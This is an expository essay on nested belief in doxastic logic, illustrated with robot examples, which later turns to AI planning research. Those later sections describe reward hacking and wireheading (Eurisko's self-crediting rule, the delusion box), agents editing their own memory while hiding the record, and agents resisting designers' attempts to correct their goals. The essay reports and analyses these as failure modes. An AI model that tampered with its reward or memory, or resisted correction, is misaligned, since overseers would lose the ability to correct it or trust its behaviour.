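# Believing a proposition and believing that a later self or another agent believes it

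## What is the difference between a belief and a belief about a belief?

Believing something and believing that someone believes it are different states of mind. A pedestrian can think that a bridge is safe, or think that the engineer thinks so, and can hold either opinion without the other. The same is true of one's own future beliefs: a patient going under anaesthetic may expect to wake up convinced that it is still morning, while knowing that it will be late afternoon. Logicians use the term "nested belief" for a belief that some agent believes something. Three fields study nested beliefs: doxastic logic (the logic of belief), formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), and agent foundations (a branch of AI safety research that works with idealised models of reasoning agents). One proposal that draws on all three is that an artificial agent should store its beliefs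 about the world separately from its beliefs about what it or others will believe, and should not infer one from the other without a reason.

"Agent" covers both people and machines. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, defined an agent as anything whose state one chooses to describe in terms of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. By this definition, even a light switch is an agent if we describe it as passing current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham added that we gain nothing from this description because we already understand switches.

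An agent believes a proposition, which is either true or false. On the traditional view that Bradley (2013) describes, a proposition is permanently true or false, unlike the sentence "It is Tuesday", which is true one day and false the next. The belief that a door is locked at nine and the belief that it is open at noon can both be true, because they are about different times.

Suppose, then, that a delivery robot works in an office building. At 9:00 it has just watched a caretaker lock door 4 for the day. Let P be the proposition that door 4 is locked at noon today, and count the door as open if it is not locked. The robot believes P. It also knows its maintenance schedule: at noon an update will load an old map that shows door 4 open, and the robot will then believe the map. Finally, it knows that a second robot, a sweeper that has used the old map all week, already expects the door to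 be open. So the delivery robot's store at 9:00 holds three entries:

- Door 4 is locked at noon.
- My later self will believe, at noon, that door 4 is open.
- The sweeper believes, now, that door 4 is open at noon.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski distinguishes an agent-moment (an agent at one specific time, when a single decision occurs) from an agent over time, which is a collection of agent-moments. The robot at 9:00 and its later self at noon are two agent-moments of one agent over time, and they may disagree.

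Beliefs also come in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, lists the usual norms for an agent's credences at a single time: no credence is negative, a necessary proposition gets credence 1, and the credence that one of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each. A robot with credence 0.95 in P must therefore have credence 0.05 in not-P. It may also have credence 0.99 that its noon self will have a credence of only 0.02 in P. The robot's present credence in P fixes its credence in not-P, but the norms don't make it fix the robot's credence in a proposition about its noon self's opinions.

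### The belief operator

Caie's *Doxastic Logic* traces the field to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work, which treated "Alpha believes that" as an operator, a symbol that turns one sentence into another. Caie points out that Hintikka's theory doesn't cover how an agent's beliefs at different times should fit together. Shoham attached a time to the operator as well as an agent, and called the combination somewhat novel but straightforward. B(a,t) P means that agent a believes at time t that P. These operators can be nested. In Shoham's example, agent a believes at time 3 that at time 10 agent b will believe that at time 7 a liked b. The example has a separate time for each of the two beliefs and for the liking.

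With d for the delivery robot, s for the sweeper and ¬ for "not", the three entries become:

- P
- B(d,12) ¬P
- B(s,9) ¬P

To describe the delivery robot, an outsider puts B(d,9) in front of each formula. The letter d only names a robot. Whether the delivery robot recognises d as itself is a separate question, which philosophers discuss as de se belief.

The standard reading of the operator uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open, and B(a,t) P is true exactly when P is true in every world that a leaves open at t. If the delivery robot has no opinion on whether the lift works, it leaves open some worlds with a working lift and some with a broken one. It believes that door 4 is locked at noon, so the door is locked at noon in all of these worlds.

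Logicians then add axioms. In the table, B stands for one agent's beliefs at one time, and the letters on the left are the axioms' traditional names.

| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure (K) | B(P → Q) → (BP → BQ) | An agent who believes that P implies Q, and believes P, also believes Q. |
| Belief in logical truths (N) | if P is a theorem, so is BP | The agent believes every theorem of the logic. |
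| Consistency (D) | BP → ¬B¬P | An agent who believes P does not also believe not-P. |
| Positive introspection (4) | BP → BBP | An agent who believes P believes that it believes P. |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬BP → B¬BP | An agent who does not believe P believes that it does not believe P. |

In terms of worlds, consistency means the agent leaves at least one world open. The introspection axioms together mean that in every world the agent leaves open, it has exactly the beliefs it actually has.

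The formula BP → P, "if the agent believes P, then P", is deliberately left out because even an ideal believer, on this picture, may believe falsehoods. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives as an example of an epistemic principle the formula that whatever an agent knows is true. If the delivery robot learned that the sweeper *knows* the door is open, it could conclude that the door is open, but it could not conclude this just from learning that the sweeper believes it. The converse formula, P → BP, is also left out. It is easy to confuse with N, but N applies only to theorems, and the claim that a caretaker locked door 4 is not a theorem.

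No real agent satisfies all of these axioms, and people dispute some of them even as ideals. Williams (2007), in *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, objects to the principle that a rational agent believes every consequence of its beliefs. Someone who doesn't know what a plutocracy is can believe that Singapore is a democracy without believing that it is either a democracy or a plutocracy, and Williams sees no failure of rationality there. Caie prefers to treat the axioms as one idealisation among several. He warns against turning them directly into duties, because an ideal agent would plausibly believe that it is ideal, and an ordinary agent should not have to believe that of itself. The idealisation helps with the door example, because if the three entries are consistent for a reasoner that draws every consequence, they contain no contradiction that a weaker reasoner could have missed.

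The three entries are consistent, and two worlds are enough to prove it. In world u the door is locked at noon, and in world v it is open. Suppose that in both worlds the delivery robot considers only u possible at 9:00 and only v possible at noon, and the sweeper considers only v possible at 9:00. All the axioms in the table then hold for each of the three agent-moments. Now take u as the actual world. P is true there, and so are B(d,12) ¬P and B(s,9) ¬P, because the door is open in v, the only world that the noon delivery robot and the 9:00 sweeper consider possible. Since the delivery robot considers only u possible at 9:00, it believes all three entries then.

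World u also shows that neither "P" nor "my later self will believe P" entails the other. In u the door is locked, but the noon robot does not believe that it is locked and falsely believes that it is open. So a proposition can be true without the later self believing it, and the later self can believe one that is false. The robot need not have forgotten anything for this to happen. In this model the noon robot still believes that its 9:00 self took the door to be locked, but thinks that self was wrong.

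The robot's beliefs contradict each other only if it drops the belief operator and stores "my later self will believe that the door is open" as "the door is open". It then believes both that the door is open and that it is not.

### What is special about the present self

G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." This is puzzling because the statement could be true if the speaker had forgotten the visit. Believing it without saying it is just as absurd. The robot's version is "door 4 is locked at noon, and I do not now believe that it is", or P ∧ ¬B(d,9) P, where ∧ means "and".

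Caie reproduces Hintikka's proof that an agent who satisfies the axioms can never believe such a sentence:

1. Suppose the robot does believe it: B(d,9)(P ∧ ¬B(d,9) P).
2. By closure it believes each half: B(d,9) P and B(d,9) ¬B(d,9) P.
3. From B(d,9) P, positive introspection gives B(d,9) B(d,9) P.
4. The robot now believes that it believes P and believes that it does not, which breaks consistency.

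Changing the inner 9 to a 12 gives the sentence "door 4 is locked at noon, and at noon I will not believe it". Steps 1 to 3 still hold, but step 4 no longer produces a contradiction, because "I believe P at 9:00" is consistent with "I do not believe P at noon". Replacing the inner d with s also removes the contradiction. The robot then believes that the door is locked and that its later self, or the sweeper, does not believe it.

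Williams reaches the absurdity by assuming less. He needs only the premise that whoever believes a conjunction believes both halves. Anyone who believes "P, and I do not believe P" then believes P, which makes the second half false, so the belief falsifies itself, and a little reflection is enough to see this. The variant "P, and I believe not-P" can be true while one believes it, but only if one holds contradictory beliefs. Williams's argument seems more useful for actual agents, since it does not depend on perfect introspection. However, it applies only to the present self. The delivery robot's belief in P at 9:00 does not falsify a claim about what the sweeper believes.

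Some philosophers find some of the same absurdity in the future tense. Bovens (1995), in *P and I will believe that not-P*, started from such a sentence to ask what constraints hold between a rational agent's beliefs at different times. "It will rain, and I will believe that it will not" sounds odd from someone with no reason to expect a mistake. The delivery robot has such a reason, the old map, and stating it seems to remove most of the oddness.

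The introspection axioms have a further consequence, which may explain why belief and belief about belief are so easy to run together. For a fully introspective agent at a single time, BP and BBP always come as a pair. Positive introspection takes the agent from BP to BBP. In the other direction, suppose it believed that it believed P but did not in fact believe P. By negative introspection it would also believe that it did not believe P, and its beliefs would be inconsistent. Such an agent even believes every statement of the form "if I now believe P, then P". If it believes P, the conditional follows from P. If it does not, it believes that it does not, and the conditional follows from that. (A formal system that proves such conditionals about its own proofs runs into Löb's theorem, by which it can do so only where it already proves P.)

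None of this carries over to other agents, or to the same agent at other times. At 9:00 the delivery robot believes that the statement "if I believe at noon that the door is open, then it is open" is false. An agent's trust in its present beliefs follows from the axioms, but its trust in a later self needs some other basis.

Williams would say that people can be wrong even about what they presently believe. A man may sincerely deny believing that women are inferior while his behaviour shows that he does believe it. Williams therefore finds "P, and I do not believe that I believe P" less absurd than Moore's original. Someone who believes it can be right, though they fail to recognise one of their own beliefs, which Williams considers a minor fault. He also thinks it perfectly reasonable to believe that at least one of one's beliefs is false. An agent can believe this about its beliefs as a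 whole, but it cannot single out P as the false one while it still believes P.

### The proposal in three rules

No single text seems to have founded the proposal for artificial agents. It comes to three rules:

1. The agent keeps "P", "my later self will believe P" and "that other agent believes P" as separate entries.
2. No entry turns into another automatically, in either direction.
3. The agent may pass from one entry to another only by way of an explicit premise about how the other believer came by the belief.

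Agents written in AGENT-0, the small programming language in which Shoham tried out his ideas, cannot hold beliefs about beliefs. To make consistency easy to check, Shoham barred belief operators from the facts an agent can store, so an AGENT-0 robot cannot record that the sweeper *believes* the door is open. He also called the agents "completely gullible" because they accept any fact another agent tells them and retract whatever stored fact contradicts it. If the sweeper told an AGENT-0 delivery robot that door 4 was open, the robot would delete P, whatever it had seen the caretaker do. Shoham knew this was a simplification, and wrote that the field would ultimately need a theory of authority to dictate whether an agent believes new information. Rule three requires part of such a theory.

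Reasoning from what a later self will believe risks circularity. A reader who commented on *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You* described someone who predicts that he will raise his belief in X to 93% and therefore raises it to 93% today, which makes the prediction true. He could come to believe any nonsense this way. But the same reader thought that if you are about to open a box, and everything you can imagine seeing inside would convince you of X, you may as well believe X now. Rule three accounts for the difference, because only the person with the box has a premise, beyond the prediction itself, about where the later belief will come from.

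For the robot, such a premise has the form "if the sweeper believes Q, and got that belief in manner C, then Q". Let Q be "door 4 is open at noon". If C is "by looking at the door after the caretaker had reopened it for the day", the premise is plausible, and the robot can use closure to conclude Q. If C is "by reading last month's map", nobody should accept the premise. The same test applies to the noon update. The 9:00 robot has some reason to defer to its later self's belief if that belief will come from a camera check at noon, but none if it will come from the old map. Van Fraassen (1995) mentions a much older case of a foreseen lapse, in which Ulysses expects the sirens to derange his beliefs. Critics had used this case against van Fraassen's Reflection principle, the rule that present credence should match expected later credence.

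Inferring another agent's belief from a fact about the world also requires a premise. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) consider an observer who knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, and wants to infer what she believes about the weather. In their logic, under certain constraints, the observer can soundly do this by running Mary's evidence through his own reasoning mechanism. The simulation requires Mary's evidence. The delivery robot saw the caretaker and the sweeper did not, so the delivery robot cannot infer the sweeper's opinion from its own reasons for P.

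The premise that rule three requires can be general, so an agent need not document the origin of every belief it relies on, which few agents could do. For example, "the sweeper's reports about doors come from its camera, and are right nineteen times in twenty" would cover thousands of reports. Memory is a harder case. Shoham assumed that agents keep their past beliefs until they learn something contradictory, so what an earlier self believed automatically becomes what the present self believes. Without some such default, an agent would have to re-establish everything at every moment. So the ban in rule two makes most sense for later selves and other agents. Even there, it leaves open what to do when a well-supported step from their belief to the agent's own yields ¬P and the store already contains P. That is a problem of belief revision, which has a large separate literature that Caie surveys.

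### Simple and reflective belief

A more recent, related distinction concerns ways of reasoning rather than facts such as the state of a door. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski separates simple belief in a doctrine, which means accepting and using its explicit content, from reflective belief, which means accepting the further claims that would justify it. He takes the idea from logic. A consistent system of axioms such as set theory cannot prove its own consistency, but the mathematicians who use it believe it is consistent and would stop using it if they seriously doubted this, so their working assumptions go beyond the axioms.

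Neither kind of belief implies the other. Demski illustrates this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the rules require us to be consequentialists, good people follow duties, and virtue ethics is what actually works. If this were true, someone who judged moral theories by their consequences would endorse virtue ethics while still reasoning as a consequentialist. Demski calls an agent reflectively consistent only when it endorses the method it uses. He gives no formal definition of reflective belief, suspects that several are possible, and does not expect the terms to last.

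His example of a coin shows the gap in a reasoner that makes no errors by its own standards. A Bayesian, who updates credences by the rules of probability, watches a series of tosses and considers only two hypotheses: that the coin lands heads one time in three, and that it lands tails one time in three. The coin is actually fair, so the Bayesian will alternate forever between favouring one hypothesis and favouring the other. A simple Bayesian can recognise that this might happen, and can prefer to settle on an even split between the hypotheses or to add "the coin is fair" to the list, although Bayesian updating allows neither. A Bayesian who also believes that one of the available hypotheses has to be best will think endless alternation is impossible, and so will see nothing to correct.

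## Why must a planning agent keep the two apart?

A delivery robot that merged its entries about the door would contradict itself. A robot that makes plans has a more practical reason to distinguish "P" from "my later self will believe P". Some of its actions change only what its later self will believe. If the robot can't tell a change in belief from a change in the world, it will sometimes choose those actions.

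Suppose the robot comes to a footbridge and has credence 0.7 that the bridge is sound. Crossing pays +1 if the bridge is sound and −1 if it is not, and staying on the near side pays 0. The robot has three plans:

- Cross at once. This is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
- Inspect the bridge first, at no cost and with no chance of error, and cross only if it is sound. This is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
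- Edit its own memory so that its later self is certain that the bridge is sound, and will therefore cross. This is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The value of information is what an agent gains on average by learning something before it acts. Here it is 0.3, all from the three cases in ten where the bridge is weak and the robot stays off it. The edit adds nothing, because the robot crosses the same bridge with or without it.

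A robot might score each plan by how strongly its later self will believe, just before acting, that the bridge is sound, or by the payoff its later self will expect at that point.

| Plan | Actual expected payoff | Later self's average credence in "sound" | Payoff the later self expects, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Inspect, then decide | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Edit memory, then cross | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

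The edit ranks first by either of these scores. But for the first two plans, the last column agrees with the actual payoff. An agent that learns only from genuine evidence could therefore score plans by its later self's expectations for years without making a mistake. The fault would appear only once the agent could alter its own memory.

With these numbers the edit does little harm, since a robot with credence 0.7 would cross without it. If the credence is 0.4, crossing loses 0.2 on average, so the robot should stay where it is, or inspect, which is worth 0.4, but the edited robot crosses. A robot that scores plans by what it will later believe still gives the edit the highest possible score.

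### What makes a later belief worth having

Real inspections make mistakes. If the robot's credence is again 0.7 and the inspection is right with probability a, whether the bridge is sound or weak, then crossing only after a good report has an expected payoff of 0.7a − 0.3(1 − a), or a − 0.3. At a = 0.9 this is 0.6. At a = 0.7 it is 0.4, which is no better than crossing at once. A bad report from an inspection that unreliable would lower the robot's credence only to 0.5, where it is indifferent between crossing and staying. The memory edit is like an inspector who calls every bridge sound, so it gives the robot no evidence about this one.

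Even a perfect inspection has no value if the robot can't act on it. If a conveyor will carry the robot over the bridge whatever it believes, its prospects stay at 0.4. In this example, a later belief has value only through its connection with the truth and the acts it guides. An agent may also care about peace of mind, but it can then treat peace of mind as a further fact about the future, with its own payoff.

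A planner that stores both "the bridge is sound" and "my later self will believe that the bridge is sound", each with a probability, still can't choose well. Suppose the robot's sensor is broken and reads "sound" at random seven times in ten, and its later self will trust it. The robot's credence is 0.7 that the bridge is sound and 0.7 that its later self will believe so, exactly as with the perfect inspection. But the later self now crosses seven times in ten regardless of the bridge's condition, so the plan is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is less than crossing at once.

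The planner lacks the link between the entries, which consists of the probability of the later belief if the bridge is sound and its probability if the bridge is weak. These probabilities are 1 and 0 for the perfect inspection, 0.7 and 0.7 for the broken sensor, and 1 and 1 for the edit. They express numerically the premise about a belief's origin that the three-rule proposal requires.

### What *Creating Friendly AI* proposes

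*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) is an early and detailed treatment of this problem for artificial agents, in the form of a near-book-length design for an AI that benefits people. Wireheading is the failure in which an indicator of success replaces success itself. Yudkowsky quotes an actual case from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and rated their worth. Lenat eventually found that one rule had earned nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. He responded by putting a small part of the code where the program could not change it, which Yudkowsky considers workable for early systems but not for the long term.

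Yudkowsky's rule is that an AI comparing possible futures should check how far each one fulfils the supergoals it has now, and ignore how far it would fulfil the future AI's supergoals. In a footnote, he allows a present AI to accept a future AI's different supergoals if they came about in a way that the present AI recognises as valid, but he doesn't count wireheading as a valid way. Some people argue that wireheading is inevitable, because whichever piece of code signals that a goal has been achieved will become the real goal. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, a mind that had to confuse success with its counter of successes should go on to confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, with no obvious place to stop.

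Suppose an AI assigns 90% probability to the claim that some subgoal leads to its parent goal. Raising the stored probability to 100% would make the AI put more effort into the subgoal, so the change looks useful if the AI considers only that subgoal. The change stops being desirable once the AI can predict far enough ahead to see the effect on its other goals, because the subgoal serves the parent goal no better than before.

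The general distinction behind this is between a map and its territory. An AI that can edit its own concepts can change the colour stored under "sky" from blue to green. The question for Yudkowsky is whether it understands that the actual sky keeps its colour. He applies this to three ways in which an AI might understand its supergoal, which he names Friendliness:

- It aims at whatever its concept of Friendliness contains. It can then succeed by replacing the content with something easier, which is wireheading.
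- It aims at the current description of Friendliness. It won't replace the description, but it will also resist programmers who try to correct it.
- It aims at something outside itself that the current description approximates. It then has no reason to tamper, and it can accept corrections as information.

Yudkowsky recommends the third. Under it, a future with a 90% chance of fitting the current description, which itself has a 90% chance of being correct, has an 81% chance of meeting the AI's goal. As in the bridge inspection, the AI also has a reason to learn more, in this case about its goal. In his example, it has a 50% chance of choosing correctly if it doesn't ask the programmers and a 90% chance if it does. He therefore wants it to value its future self's knowledge, because that self will act on it.

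He treats other people's beliefs the same way, as evidence whose strength depends on how they arise. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. In 9,000 of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity leads to discoveries and the programmers say it does. In only 9, they say it does but it doesn't. Hearing them say it should raise the AI's estimate to 99.9%. If the AI later finds that one in five of their "99% certain" statements is wrong, it will start to treat "99%" as 80%.

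These passages distinguish a concept from what it refers to, mostly in the case of goals. None of them requires the AI to store "a future AI will believe P" separately from "P", but an AI that respected the distinction would have little difficulty doing so.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), study a neighbouring case, in which the agent tampers with its senses but not its memory. They begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment that fits its history, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. To this they add a delusion box, a program between the world and the agent's sensors that transforms each observation before the agent receives it. Every action now has two parts, one that acts on the world and one that rewrites the program.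 They then compare four agents that differ in what they count as success.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It sets the delusion box to show a reward of 1 forever. If the agent expects a reward of r in a world where the box exists but goes unused, it will turn to the box at the latest when its credence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had earlier argued similarly that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

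A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined purely by what it observes, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose a box that supplies false observations could satisfy the goal with one of them, while achieving the goal without the box takes eleven steps. The agent will then prefer to try the box even if its credence that the box exists is only about one in a thousand.

A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it sets the box to produce something predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which wants to rule out as many candidate environments as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns very little from observations it wrote itself.

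Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as statements supported by arguments, rather than as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge seeker covers an ideal version that fully knows its environment when it chooses its actions. They only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

The reinforcement learner need not have any false beliefs. It wrote the program in the box, and everything it observes apart from the reward still comes from the world. Ring and Orseau liken it to a drug user who can still reason. An agent with accurate beliefs can therefore go wrong in this way because its utility function depends only on the reward signal. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker are worse off because they have to overwrite their other observations too, so they can no longer observe the world.

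Blindness becomes dangerous once the environment can damage the agent's code. In a simplified version of this case, Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal reinforcement learner acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it must stay intact to keep the box set to 1. It therefore has to know about real dangers. The prediction seeker does too, but learning about them means making prediction errors.

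They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. This seems hasty, because a robot that wanted only to learn would inspect the bridge but have no reason to cross it once it had the answer.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

Bill Hibbard's remedy, set out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), was to change the utility function's input. His later paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* summarizes the construction. The agent looks for a program that could have produced its observations in response to its actions. It scores each candidate by the probability the program gives to the history of actions and observations, multiplied by 2 to the power of minus the program's length, and takes the highest-scoring one as its model of the environment. The utility function is then a procedure applied to that model.

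In the footbridge case, such a procedure would find the bridge and the robot in the model and check whether the robot got across. Setting a camera to show a sound bridge would not help, as long as the model records that the robot set the camera. Hibbard thinks this is the natural way to design a complex agent anyway, since designers think about what they want in terms of the environment rather than sensor readings.

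The approach has some drawbacks. Hibbard's later agent also learns to predict its own calculations of value, so that it can estimate what more computing power would do for it. This is circular, because the values depend on the utility function, the utility function depends on the model, and the model now includes the values. Hibbard avoids the circularity by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. He has no such fix for the model's inaccuracy. The agent learns its model from a limited history with limited computing power, so the model is only approximately right, and Hibbard accepts that an agent with an approximate utility function may act against its designers' intentions. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* extends the self-modelling approach to agents that might corrupt the source of their rewards.

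An agent with a well-designed utility function might still replace it with one that is easier to satisfy. *Model-based Utility Functions* includes a proposition that the agent won't choose to do this if it modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value.

### Judging by present or by future standards

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, strengthened Hibbard's result that at least one optimal way of acting involves no self-modification. They wanted to show that no optimal way of acting involves harmful self-modification. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of either a new utility function or a new policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) for the agent's next step. They compare three ways of scoring an action.

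| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects its later self to follow | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The later self's | Present or later | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The later self's | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is a chess program that receives rewards for legal moves and for wins, and finds a bug that lets it rewrite its own utility function. The hedonistic version installs a function that always returns 1. If it multiplies utility by 0.9 for each step of delay, the total comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any future could give. The realistic version foresees that, with that function, its later self would no longer care about winning and would therefore win less. That is a loss by its present utility function, so it does not use the bug.

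The hedonistic agent makes the same mistake about utility as the robot that prefers to edit its memory makes about belief. The ignorant agent judges the future by the right standard but does not account for how its later self may differ. An ignorant robot with credence 0.4 in the bridge would predict that it will stay put whether or not it edits its memory. It would therefore see no difference between the options, and might make the edit and then cross.

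The model doesn't cover edits to memory, because Everitt and colleagues assume that self-modification leaves the agent's beliefs about its environment unchanged. The footbridge case still fits if the edit is treated as the adoption of a new policy, "cross, whatever the evidence". Their theorem on realistic agents then implies that a robot with credence 0.4 will refuse the edit. A robot with credence 0.7 and no inspection available might accept it, since the new policy does no worse than crossing at once and the theorem allows either choice in a tie. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, dealt with memory more directly, in a framework where an agent's memory is part of the environment and can be altered by it.

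The theorem applies only to situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it and how. Everitt and colleagues also list some unwelcome consequences of being realistic. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. If it is supposed to learn its utility function over time, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. Yudkowsky had described the same resistance in an AI that treats its supergoals as certain. If it has three supergoals and the programmers want to remove one, it predicts that a successor with two will fulfil only two of the current three, so it refuses the change.

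The rule "judge by present standards" needs a qualification when it is extended from goals to beliefs. When the robot values the inspection at 0.7, it calculates with its present credence, but the gain exists only because its later self will act on a different credence. If the robot made its later self keep the present credence of 0.7, it would lose that gain. So a good planner keeps its present goals but lets its later self have better beliefs, and to recognise better beliefs it must use the link between those beliefs and the truth.

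### The objection that an agent never gets past its beliefs

One objection is that the robot can't compare its plans with the bridge itself. It has only a stored credence that the bridge is sound, so scoring a plan by whether the bridge is sound seems to mean scoring it by a belief.

The robot uses its present belief, which describes a predicted world containing both a bridge and a later self. In one predicted future, the bridge is weak, the later self is certain that it is sound, and the robot falls. The present robot can tell from this prediction both what the bridge is like and what its later self believes, and it can give that future a score of −1. It needs only its own present beliefs to do this. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about concepts. A thought that uses the concept "sky" is already about the sky, and thinking about the concept itself takes a further concept.

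The objection has a mathematical version that is harder to answer. Hibbard's agent computes its model from its history of actions and observations, so its utility is ultimately a function of that history, just like the reinforcement learner's. This version asks why only one of them would use the delusion box. They differ in which parts of the history affect utility. The reinforcement learner's utility depends only on the latest reward. A utility function that also depends on the agent's actions can treat a reward reading of 1 differently when the agent has just set it to 1. Everitt and colleagues call this the main advantage of general utility functions over rewards, since it can prevent some kinds of self-delusion.

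An edit that also erases its own record would defeat this safeguard. The later self would remember a sound bridge, find no trace of tampering, and could go onto a weak bridge without making any error in reasoning. The planner has to reject such an edit beforehand, while it still knows what the edit would do. Yudkowsky expects that an AI which accidentally confused its thoughts with reality would be corrected when its predictions failed, much as a person who denies that a stove is hot learns otherwise by touching it. But the robot may not survive its first failed prediction about the bridge.

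The reply to the objection doesn't make the agent's present beliefs true, either. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He has no interest in deceiving himself, and he judges his plan by the world he predicts, in which his hair ends up dry.

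## How does an agent represent that the believer is itself, now or later?

A plan that relies on "my later self" works only if the robot can tell which agent in its predictions will be itself. The formula for the delivery robot's mistaken belief at noon, B(d,12) ¬P, doesn't identify d as the robot doing the planning, because a robot can use the name d correctly without knowing that d is its own name.

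In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of spilt sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker each time he went round the counter, and eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he dealt with the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

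Perry argued that this new belief can be described only with the word "I". If he had forgotten his own name, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and kept looking for the shopper responsible. The same goes for any description, such as "the only bearded man in the shop". Everyone else in the shop could also have believed these things without touching Perry's sack. Words like "I", "now" and "here" are indexicals, which refer to different things depending on who uses them, when and where. Perry called the indexical in his example essential because no name or description can replace it.

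The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) distinguishes several arguments that such cases support, one of which starts from ignorance. Rudolf Lingens, another of Perry's characters, has lost his memory and is wandering around the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still doesn't know who or where he is. David Lewis described a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis concluded that, since they already know every fact about their world, they must lack some other kind of knowledge.

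Another argument starts from differences in behaviour. Two hikers, John and David, both believe that a bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. One person can also act differently at two times while holding the same belief. A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he gets up from his desk only when he comes to believe that it starts now. This argument seems safer to build on than the one about omniscient gods, because someone who distrusts their intuitions about such gods can still accept that people with the same information act differently.

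### De dicto, de re and de se

Anyone who reports a belief about a person has to choose how to refer to that person. In an example from Rapaport's *Logical Foundations for Belief Representation* (1986), John has just become the editor of the journal *Cognitive Science* but hasn't been told yet. He believes that the editor is rich, because the post is known for its large salary. He has also just lost his own money on the stock market.

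| Report | Example | Is it true of John? |
|---|---|---|
| De dicto: describes the person as the believer would | John believes that the editor of *Cognitive Science* is rich. | Yes |
| De re: picks out the person in the reporter's own way | John believes of John that he is rich. | Yes, since John is the editor |
| De se: represents a belief that the believer would express with "I" | John believes that he himself is rich. | No |

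Rapaport thinks that de dicto and de re are two ways of reporting a belief, and doubts that they are two different states of mind. He thinks a de se belief can be reported either way. Hector-Neri Castañeda had studied the "he himself" in such reports since the 1960s and called it a quasi-indicator. Rapaport writes it as "he*".

If a computer replaced "the editor" with "he himself" in John's belief that the editor is rich, because John is the editor, it would conclude that John thinks himself rich. That contradicts what it already knows. The distinction also matters for predicting what people will do. If Mary is the tallest woman in Muir Woods and comes to believe that a tree is about to fall on the tallest woman in Muir Woods, she is unlikely to jump aside unless she also believes that she herself is that woman.

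### Centred worlds

Lewis's solution was to treat what people believe as propositions about a position in the world rather than about the world itself. A centred world ⟨w, t, i⟩ consists of a possible world w with a marked time t and a marked individual i. Each of Lewis's gods is unable to rule out two centred worlds with the same w and t but different i.

Let R(w, t, i) be the set of centred worlds that individual i leaves open at time t in world w. Individual i then believes a claim exactly when the claim is true at every centred world in this set. If a claim concerns only the world, such as "door 4 is open at noon", its truth at a centred world depends on w alone. The other two claims that the robot needs are:

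- "My later self will believe at noon that door 4 is open." This is true at ⟨w, t, i⟩ if, in w, individual i believes at noon that the door is open.
- "Unit 7 will believe at noon that door 4 is open." This is true at ⟨w, t, i⟩ if, in w, unit 7 believes at noon that the door is open, whoever i is.

Suppose the building has two delivery robots of the same model, unit 7 and unit 8. Unit 7 will load the old map at noon and unit 8 will not. At 9:00 unit 7 has just restarted and can't tell from its memory which unit it is, although it knows everything else about the building. It leaves open two centred worlds, ⟨w, 9:00, unit 7⟩ and ⟨w, 9:00, unit 8⟩. In both, unit 7 will believe at noon that the door is open, so the robot believes that unit 7 will believe this. But "my later self will believe it" is true only in the one marked with unit 7, so the robot has no opinion on that. It can send unit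 7 a warning by name, but it doesn't know whether it needs to store one in its own memory.

Positive introspection, the step from BP to BBP, depends on how the agent represents itself. Rapaport criticises the AI researcher Kurt Konolige for a version of this axiom that uses names, in which "S believes P" leads to "S believes that S believes P", because S might not know that he is S. The restarted robot believes that it* believes the door is locked, but it need not believe that unit 7 does, since it might not know that it is unit 7.

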